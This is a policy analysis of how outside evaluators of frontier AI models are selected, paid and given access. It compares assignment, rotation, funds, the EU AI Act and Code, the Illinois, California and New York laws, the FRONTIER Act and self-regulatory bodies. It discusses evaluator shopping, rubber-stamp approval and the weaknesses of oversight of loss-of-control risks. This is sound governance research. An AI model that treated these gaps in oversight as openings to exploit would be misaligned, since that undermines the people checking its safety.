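In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, but it could take its next security to another agency. Two years later, the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than the issuer, choose the agency that gave each new structured security (one assembled from many loans) its first rating. The issuer could then have bought additional ratings from any agency.

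Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the commission never introduced assignment. One objection was that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to be accurate. A board can address this by giving more work to agencies with better records, which it can measure because thousands of securities eventually either default or don't. AI evaluators don't build up a comparable record, and doing so would require many AI disasters.

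### Four ways to make the choice

An invented example shows how much the method of selection can matter. A model has a serious flaw that evaluator A would catch 90% of the time, B 80%, C 60% and D 30%. The developer knows roughly how strict each evaluator is and wants a clean report.

| Who chooses | Evaluator | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, freely | D | 30% |
| The developer, from a licensed list that excludes D | C | 60% |
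| A random draw from all four | Any | 65% |
| A random draw after the developer vetoes one | B, C or D | 57% |
| A random draw between the two best | A or B | 85% |
| A fixed rotation through all four | Each in turn | 65% on average |
| A fund | Whichever it prefers | 30% to 90% |

In this example, a licensed list does almost as well as a draw from all four evaluators. But the developer will always choose the weakest evaluator on the list, so the result depends on the minimum standard for a licence. If the licensing body had approved D, the list would have achieved nothing.

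Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. By default, however, a developer would engage its own qualified evaluator. Under one of the framework's enforcement options, an agency could object that the evaluator was unqualified or not disinterested enough, and could seek to ban the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem.

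A rating agency could rate the reasoning in an evaluator's reports without knowing whether the conclusions were correct, but a well-argued report can still be wrong. The agency would also need to read the unredacted reports, because an evaluator can look less rigorous than it is if the developer has redacted the evaluator's best evidence.

The small number of evaluators limits what a random draw can do. SecureBio tests biological risks and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, so a sensible scheme would draw separately within each speciality. If three organisations can do a particular job, but one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, only one is left. Assigning it still stops the developer from hiring a worse one, but the choice is no longer random. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has all the necessary expertise.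 A scheme could then assign a lead evaluator and let it bring in specialists.

A fund can match evaluators to the work better than a random draw can. But a fund that relies on voluntary contributions, like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose, may prefer evaluators that none of its members object to. Shopping would then continue, with the industry rather than a single company choosing D. A fund could reduce this risk by drawing at random whenever more than one evaluator suited the job.

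Fixed rotation has a different weakness. The developer knows in advance who will evaluate it each year, so it could schedule its riskiest release for evaluator D's turn.

### What rotation costs

With rotation, a new team may notice problems the old one had stopped seeing, and a team in its final year has no contract renewal to protect. When Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress left it out of the Act. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the plant still chose the next auditor, so a firm about to lose one client needed a reputation for leniency to attract another.

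Each change of evaluator also throws away knowledge of the company. Say an evaluator spends 20 weeks a year at a developer. Learning the internal systems takes 8 weeks in its first year, and catching up on changes takes 2 weeks in each later year. If evaluators serve terms of T years, the average time left for investigation is

18 − 6/T weeks a year.

One-year terms leave 12 weeks, three-year terms 16 and six-year terms 17. Annual rotation therefore wastes much time, but a three-year term loses little compared with a six-year term. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has to invest in getting to know a client.

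If the company keeps rebuilding its systems, so that catching up takes 6 weeks a year instead of 2, the formula becomes 14 − 2/T. One-year terms still leave 12 weeks, but six-year terms leave only 13.7, because the old evaluator's knowledge goes out of date almost as fast as a new one acquires it. Frequent rotation therefore loses less time in AI than it would in a slower-changing industry, but it exposes each company's secrets to more people. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve more knowledge, though the newcomers might adopt the old team's habits.

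### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum has concentrated on the terms under which evaluators work. Its AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, requires that the developer exercise no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts. METR's report on four companies and a Transluce evaluation of how models handle mental health were early uses of the standard. SecureBio follows its own principles, which expand on AEF-1, in every model assessment.

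The forum's open letter of September 2026 goes further, with five conditions for embedded evaluators:

- **Independence.** Besides its rules on payment and other business, the letter asks that frontier companies not own or govern their evaluators, and that evaluators have full editorial control.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company should embed more than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
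- **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, and have prompt, unfiltered contact with the board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits as well as secure funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators should have what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments have, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

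None of these conditions takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, but the second condition would weaken shopping. In the invented example, a developer that had to hire two evaluators would choose C and D. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would catch the flaw 72% of the time. That is better than one evaluator chosen at random, though it takes two evaluations. Both evaluators would have to be free to publish, or the developer could withhold the less favorable report.

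### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent, given their shared donors and staff. He applies a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that the AI companies were BP and Shell, and that their investors' charities funded the evaluators. He expects defenders to reply that particular donors have given away their stakes or that former employees have sold their shares, but he says his concern is the overall structure, not anyone's conduct.

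Assigning evaluators at random prevents a developer from choosing a friendly one, but if all the evaluators in the pool come from one network, random assignment can't remove an outlook they share. To answer Bak-Coleman's criticism, a fund would have to train and license evaluators from outside that network.

People involved in the project responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the checklist covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. It therefore misses anyone who has just left the company, recently consulted for it, or is waiting for a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about competing interests in the previous 48 months.

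Bak-Coleman gives examples of each. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment that METR published in November, and the checklist still recorded "No". A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote Transluce's mental-health evaluation, which covered an OpenAI model. Another researcher had left OpenAI for METR before contributing to the four-company report, whose checklist does not mention the earlier job. He doesn't show that any of these people changed a finding.

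Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars control of an evaluator by the company under evaluation but not by that company's rivals, although evaluators must disclose a rival's equity stake. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a reader of a critical report on OpenAI would want to know about the stake. Bak-Coleman points to the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let panel members with ties to a competing product discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

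The standard is partly defensible. It sets minimum conditions, and the September letter's signatories acknowledge that far more work is needed. It also includes a general duty to disclose conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator could apply to a job offer without being asked about one. METR seems to have done so, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. But a checklist is most useful when the evaluator is not especially conscientious, and questions about the past four years and about pending offers would be easy to add.

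Excluding everybody with a past connection would lose much more expertise, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues favour compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. Disclosure also works better when somebody other than the developer chooses the evaluator, such as a fund that can use a list of conflicts to rule candidates out. A developer looking for a sympathetic evaluator can use that list to find one.

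## What laws and bills require

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or any American state required frontier developers to undergo regular outside evaluation. Illinois will require it from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require it nationwide. Under the other laws, including one that licenses evaluators, developers can choose not to use an outside evaluator.

### The European Union's Act and Code

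The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest model rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Since August 2025, companies that offer new models of this kind in the EU have had to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks, but they can do all of this themselves.

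The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the company's own information doesn't settle the matter. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers only when investigating particular models.

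The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and it asks for more. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test each model with systemic risk, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as another that has already been through a full assessment.
- The developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

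Because of the second exception, the duty depends on how much evaluation capacity exists. If every qualified evaluator is busy, the developer can release its model without one. More evaluators would make this exception harder to use.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model. This includes its most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the first exception. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, but of all these texts, this requirement still comes closest to making developers contribute to capacity that others can use.

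Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The EU AI Act still requires Meta to evaluate its models, but Meta has not agreed to use outside evaluators.

Few other countries have gone as far. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Several of these governments have set up evaluation bodies, but almost none can act on what they find.

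### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit covering catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this audit the main difference between the Illinois law and earlier ones in California and New York. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies, but the law names no body to approve them. Developers will therefore presumably choose and pay their own auditors.

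"Financially independent" could refer to ownership, income or both. An auditor that owns no shares in a developer but gets 80% of its income from that developer's fees has no ownership tie, but it plainly depends on the developer for income. If Illinois reads the phrase narrowly, the requirement will mostly rule out investments, and auditors will still have an incentive to please developers to win the next contract.

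In September 2026, California adopted SB 813, which lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to act as IVOs must have the designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 so that the public can see who they are, but it doesn't require anyone to commission an audit.

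These laws could still affect developers, because a hospital buying an AI system could ask for a report from a designated IVO, and an insurer could ask for one before offering cover. Designation also gives the state a list of evaluators to use if it later makes evaluation compulsory.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require outside evaluation. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. A developer could legally use none, but it would probably have to disclose that, which might embarrass it. An early version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

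Other states are experimenting on a smaller scale. Connecticut has created a pilot that lets it select up to five IVOs to check AI systems against state standards. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

### How the IVO model works

Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), wants legislators to set the required results and let competing private IVOs choose the testing methods. Government would license the IVOs and could revoke their licences. In Fathom's original proposal, developers would take part voluntarily. Courts would presume that a developer that passed had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise.

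The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would make evaluation compulsory and put a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing. A company's duties under the act would depend on its size.

| Developer | Threshold | Outside examination |
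|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | None required |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

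The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the assessment judges whether what the company does is adequate. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test its internal agents once a year, and does so. It would pass the audit, but an IVO could still report that yearly testing is far too infrequent for agents that change every month.

A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending figure to reach the upper tiers. A start-up that spent $12 billion over three years but earned only $30 million would not even count as large, so it would face no mandatory outside evaluation, however capable its models. The June draft of the legislation set a lower threshold for IVO audits, which would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

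To get a licence, an IVO would submit its tests, its methods for keeping them current, its procedure for prescribing corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

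An IVO could keep its licence after such a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This is fair to the IVO, but it also encourages the IVO to list every weakness it can think of, because a longer list gives it more protection. Long lists make it harder for officials to see which recommendations matter.

### Access, selection and timing under the bill

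The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to give its IVO timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records that the IVO reasonably needed for its work. The developer could impose security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Under this rule, OpenAI's embedded evaluators would have had a much stronger claim to speak to employees than under the contracts they signed in November 2026.

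Refusing access could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. For a single violation, that is up to $7 million a week, which a company expecting $50 million a week from a new model might be willing to pay. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which would probably be the more serious threat.

Each developer would choose its own licensed IVO. The bill creates no common fund and doesn't routinely assign IVOs to developers. A developer may pay for its annual compliance audit, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding disclosure to later regulations. Regulators would have to decide whether an organisation that depends on developers' fees can be "independent from the artificial intelligence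 industry".

One clause could weaken the developer's control over the choice of evaluator. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, check that a company had made corrections, or respond to an incident. The order could go to the developer or to a licensed IVO, so officials might be able to pick the second evaluator themselves. The bill doesn't say who would pay that evaluator.

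Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the government first licensing one with the capacity to take on an engagement. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first IVO with capacity were then licensed on 1 April 2028, developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one, and the first report could arrive as late as autumn 2029.

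The delay allows for the scarcity of evaluators, but the period for compliance would begin for every very large developer once one IVO was licensed, even if that IVO had the staff for only one assessment. An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the result, so several IVOs could use the same biosecurity team. The bill permits this sharing but does not require it. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

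### What a favourable finding is worth

Under the FRONTIER Act, a favourable report would not give the developer immunity from lawsuits. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to say so within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

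The IVO itself would get broad immunity: nobody could sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most evaluators might refuse the work. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, and an evaluator with a $20 million budget could not pay damages on that scale. But with this much protection, a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

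Voluntary schemes, unlike mandates, need to offer developers something in return for taking part. Connecticut's pilot lets companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Kalkar and colleagues mention no such protection in the law that passed. A legal reward attracts more participants, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to developers, because a mistaken pass would then weaken victims' cases in court as well as mislead the public.

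### Objections to licensed verifiers

Fathom likes the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law, and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. Competition encourages improvement when customers want a better product, but developers may look for a lenient verifier instead.

Fathom relies on the government to revoke verifiers' licences when their work fails in practice. This works best where failures are frequent. If a bad verifier misses a danger that has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about an 82% chance that no disaster will happen in ten years. To catch the verifier before a disaster, officials would have to repeat its assessments or study near misses.

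The bill's standard is also hard to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. If an IVO multiplied likelihood by size, a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass despite a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, since the expected loss is $10 billion. Another IVO might reject any model with such a risk, even if it agreed with the first on every test result. Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVOs should not decide which risks justify government intervention. The regulations could narrow the problem by setting a maximum acceptable risk.

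Kalkar and colleagues also object that IVO laws focus too much on catastrophes and frontier companies. The same model may be harmless when it drafts emails and harmful when it screens job applicants, so they want IVOs to also examine how organisations use AI. They cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses, and rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone. Widening the remit would catch more common harms but give a small profession many more clients. Bills that concentrate on a few frontier developers create a workload that better matches the number of people able to do it.

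### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

LegiScan's tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. By December it had not become law, and Trahan was rewriting it. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so supporters will need to reintroduce it after early January 2027 to keep pursuing it.

The main dispute is over how far the federal law would override, or preempt, state laws. The June draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan also did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, outside auditing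 and incident reporting, but gave it no end date. As written, it would stop Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement, and would probably stop states from making developers pay into an evaluation fund or accept an assigned evaluator.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had released a summary of this version but not its full text. Under her proposal, a state could go beyond the federal rules, for instance by assigning evaluators at random, but someone would have to decide whether random assignment was stronger than the federal rule or only different from it.

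*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which helps Trahan in the House, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

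Industry groups want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is weaker against compulsory IVO assessments, because the July bill would apply them only to companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

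### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House want

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover more developers than the FRONTIER Act's audit and IVO duties. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's figure, and that have more than $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. It would therefore cover the start-up that falls outside the bill's upper tiers.

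Within six months of the law's enactment, each of these developers would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the company's unredacted risk report, its most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's conclusions on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It could generally publish what it liked, except for confidential information.

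Six months is fast, and is possible only because the framework doesn't require a licensing system to be in place first. As a result, early evaluators would be less thoroughly vetted. A developer could also meet the "at least one" requirement with a single evaluator, whose mistakes could go unnoticed. The framework proposes pooled funding and random assignment only as possible later measures. Developers' new risk reports would be due at least every six months, which gives evaluators a natural timetable, although the framework doesn't define "regularly."

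Anthropic says compliance should not make a company immune from lawsuits, and that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. An agency could seek a release ban if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. Anthropic's more recent lobbying appears narrower. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, which would allow government action only when an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

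OpenAI has shifted between supporting mandatory and voluntary oversight. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency and independent audits of powerful models. In March 2025, the company instead proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, with relief from state AI laws. Reuters reported in September 2026 that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Since 2025, OpenAI has consistently preferred national rules to state ones. Supporting mandatory rules in general commits it to very little on who would choose its evaluators.

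The White House has mostly opposed state mandates. In December 2025 it created a task force by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, and in a March 2026 legislative framework it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February 2026 it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader to oppose a Republican bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state Senate.

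The administration has since become more interested in oversight. IAPP reads a June executive order as a turn towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security. The September accord also endorsed outside auditing but did not require any company to accept it.

### The four decisions in each text

The table shows what each text would require of a developer that it covers.

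| Text | Undergo outside evaluation? | Pay? | Accept an assigned evaluator? | Give access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission investigates | No common fund | Yes, in an investigation | Yes, in an investigation |
| EU Code, for signatories | Yes, with two exceptions | Free model access after release; no common fund | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, annually from 2028 | Presumably its own auditor; no common fund | No | As the audit requires |
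| California SB 813 | No | No | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No common fund for evaluation | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, if large or very large | Presumably its own evaluators; no common fund | Not routinely | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes, at least one evaluator | Pooled funding suggested | Random assignment suggested | Yes |

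As expected, laws compel evaluation more often than common funding or assignment of evaluators, but only by a small margin. Three of the eight texts would make outside evaluation routine for the developers they cover, but only one of the three, the Illinois law, has been enacted. The other two are an unpassed bill and a company's proposal. The Code also makes outside evaluation routine for companies that sign it. None of the texts sets up a compulsory common fund for evaluators or routinely assigns them.

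The texts require access for evaluators about as often as they require evaluation, probably because evaluators can't do their work without it. The texts differ more in how precisely they define access. The FRONTIER Act covers records, systems and staff, while Anthropic's framework lists particular documents and adds a right to ask questions.

None of these laws and bills creates a common fund to pay evaluators. This may be because a fund needs somebody to set the contributions, collect them and decide which evaluators to pay, while a legislature can make a developer hire an evaluator without creating any new public body. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of what a fund needs, since it would set up an office to license IVOs and charge large developers a fee, but the fee would cover the cost of registering the developers and none of it would go to evaluators.

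## Designing a mandate to share capacity, and how it could fail

A law that requires developers to share evaluation capacity needs a body to collect the money, maintain the tests, decide who evaluates which model, and deal with developers that refuse to comply. Researchers have proposed a consortium and a supervised self-regulator for jobs like these, and several governments already run institutes that could take them on.

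### Three bodies that could hold shared capacity

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan et al., 2023) proposed a body to coordinate developers, evaluators and governments. Developers could join, but members with a conflict of interest might be limited to passive membership, and the other members would set standards and make decisions. The consortium could assign each frontier model to evaluators according to their strengths, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. It could also issue a limited number of certificates for each type of risk, so that evaluators compete for them, and set prices so that somebody works on every risk. Fixing prices would probably need an antitrust exemption or an order from a regulator.

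Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not settle on a source of funding. Evaluators could charge developers and pass on some of the money as dues, or governments could contribute. One model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where member states pay according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Large contributors have occasionally sought influence in proportion to their payments, mostly without success.

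The consortium is weakest at enforcing its rules and keeping its members. It could withhold its certificate, but this matters only if governments or customers insist on one. Otherwise a developer could leave as soon as an evaluation went badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that research consortia can fail when a member they depend on heavily leaves.

A self-regulator would have much more power over its members. American brokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, paid by the industry, and its membership at more than 3,000 firms. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business, and firms can appeal to the SEC and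 then to the courts.

Thomas wants Congress to make every large AI developer join a similar body and to create a new agency to supervise it. The Frontier Model Forum, which already includes most of the leading developers, would become the self-regulator. Each member would pay fees and have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The body could audit its members itself or rely on outside evaluators, but Thomas doesn't settle who would assign them. A developer that broke the rules could have its model suspended, and it couldn't avoid the suspension by resigning, because the law would require membership.

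A public institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has no members. Taxpayers fund the British institute, and its own staff run the tests. But Schwab and colleagues point out that it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit, so a company can stop submitting them. A law could require companies to submit their models without changing how the institute works. An institute can also hire private evaluators. The EU's AI Office, for example, has a contract with METR to support its methods for assessing loss of control.

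### A market instead of a single body

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring companies to hire a government-licensed private regulator, with these regulators competing for business. Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019, and the licensed verifiers in recent American bills are a version of it. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be among the companies buying these services.

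A market of private regulators shares capacity less fully than a single pool does. Suppose a test suite costs $20 million. Eight developers working alone would spend $160 million, four private regulators with a suite each would spend $80 million, and a single pool would spend $20 million. For the extra $60 million over the pool, the industry would get four different sets of tests and, if one regulator closed, others that could take over. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to operate across borders, with one country accepting tests done under another's licence, which would spread the cost of each suite further.

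But each developer would choose its own regulator and could shop for a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check the regulators' results. Such checks work better for their examples, fraudulent bank transactions and self-driving car accidents, than for rare catastrophes. Thomas adds that officials would have to develop and run their own tests to know whether the private ones were any good. If he is right, a market wouldn't save the government the expense of a public institute.

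| | Consortium | Self-regulator | Public institute | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Evaluators and developers, some of them passive | Every large developer | None | None; developers are customers |
| Budget | Undecided | Compulsory fees | Taxes, or a levy | Fees from each customer |
| Assignment of work | By the consortium | Undecided | By the institute | By the developer |
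| Enforcement | Withholding a certificate | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None, unless a law adds it | Government control of licences |
| Exit | At any time | Only by leaving the business | At any time, unless a law forbids it | To another private regulator |

A self-regulator is the best of these at collecting money but probably the worst at choosing evaluators, because the companies under evaluation would sit on its board. A mandate could therefore divide the work. A law could impose fees like FINRA's, a board with no developers on it could assign the evaluators, and a public institute could keep the most sensitive tests and repeat some of the evaluations. The drawback is that three organisations would have to agree on schedules, security and standards of evidence.

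### When a mandate outruns the supply of evaluators

None of these bodies can do much without evaluators. Suppose a law requires an evaluation of every major release in four risk areas, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Suppose also that eight developers each make six major releases a year, and that each evaluation takes eight person-months. That makes 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 evaluations and 1,536 person-months a year, which would occupy 128 people full time. Different assumptions would change this estimate a great deal.

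| Change to the example | Full-time evaluators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 128 |
| Three releases a year instead of six | 64 |
| Sixteen person-months per evaluation instead of eight | 256 |
| Each evaluator has only nine months a year for evaluations | 171 |
| A second team repeats every evaluation | 256 |
| Half the year's releases fall in one quarter | 256 during that quarter |
| Ten developers with ten releases each | 267 |

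METR and Britain's institute together have roughly 128 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated that there are a few hundred specialists worldwide. If that means 300, the basic example would take 43% of them away from their other work, including building new tests. The example also needs 32 people in each risk area, and an expert on pathogens can't fill a gap in cybersecurity.

Suppose only 60 people are available. They could complete 90 of the 192 evaluations properly, or all 192 with less than half the intended time for each. If their number grew by 30% a year, it would take three years to reach 128.

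Sharing somewhat reduces the number of people needed. If three of the eight person-months go on preparing tests, and a shared team of five in each risk area could do this for everybody, the evaluations would need 80 people and the shared teams 20, a total of 100 instead of 128.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest another way to save staff time, which is to reserve the best evaluators for models that might have new dangerous abilities. They call models at a level evaluators already understand "fringe" systems, and these would get established tests, some perhaps automated. If half of the 192 evaluations were of this kind and took two person-months each, the number of people needed would also fall to 80, even without shared test preparation.

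### Routine approval and outdated tests

Overloaded evaluators can keep up by approving models after a quick look. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain how this habit could reinforce itself. Evaluators who find serious risks delay releases and lose business, so they learn to interpret unclear evidence favourably. They then report fewer risks, which makes scrutiny seem less necessary, so they invest less in it. Some may report minor faults to look rigorous without delaying a release.

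A mandate could require evaluators to publish how long they spent and what they left out, and a second team could repeat a random tenth of the evaluations. In the basic example, that would take about 13 more people. The mandate could also allow a verdict of "not enough evidence". But if that verdict blocks a release, evaluators will face strong pressure not to give it. If it has no effect, a developer expecting a bad result could cooperate slowly and hope for that verdict instead.

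Tests written into rules can also go out of date. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Compliance is easy to check, but a refusal rate doesn't measure what an AI agent might do on a company's servers. Most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues examined instead require tests without specifying a benchmark or a pass mark. Those rules won't go out of date as quickly, but they leave unclear what would count as passing.

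FINRA's procedures offer a way to update tests without new legislation. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would use the same procedure for benchmarks and testing methods. But someone has to decide which changes are minor, and a company could present an easier test as a technical correction. A law could reserve the fast procedure for changes that make tests stricter, but then it would take months to fix a faulty test that safe models fail.

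### Large, small and foreign developers

According to Thomas, an AI self-regulator would have perhaps a dozen members, so each would have far more influence than a typical member of FINRA. He would counter this with independent directors, whistleblower protection and a supervising agency that is willing to intervene. He also argues that companies already shape policy by lobbying in private, and that a formal process would at least be public. Reforms can also follow a scandal, as they did in finance. In 1994 it emerged that dealers had been avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. The SEC then required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

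The developers' staff know the most about the models, and Thomas proposes lending some of them to the committees that write audit rules. Independent directors might then have to rely on those employees to judge whether a proposed test was too easy. Evaluators with long experience inside several companies could give the directors a second opinion.

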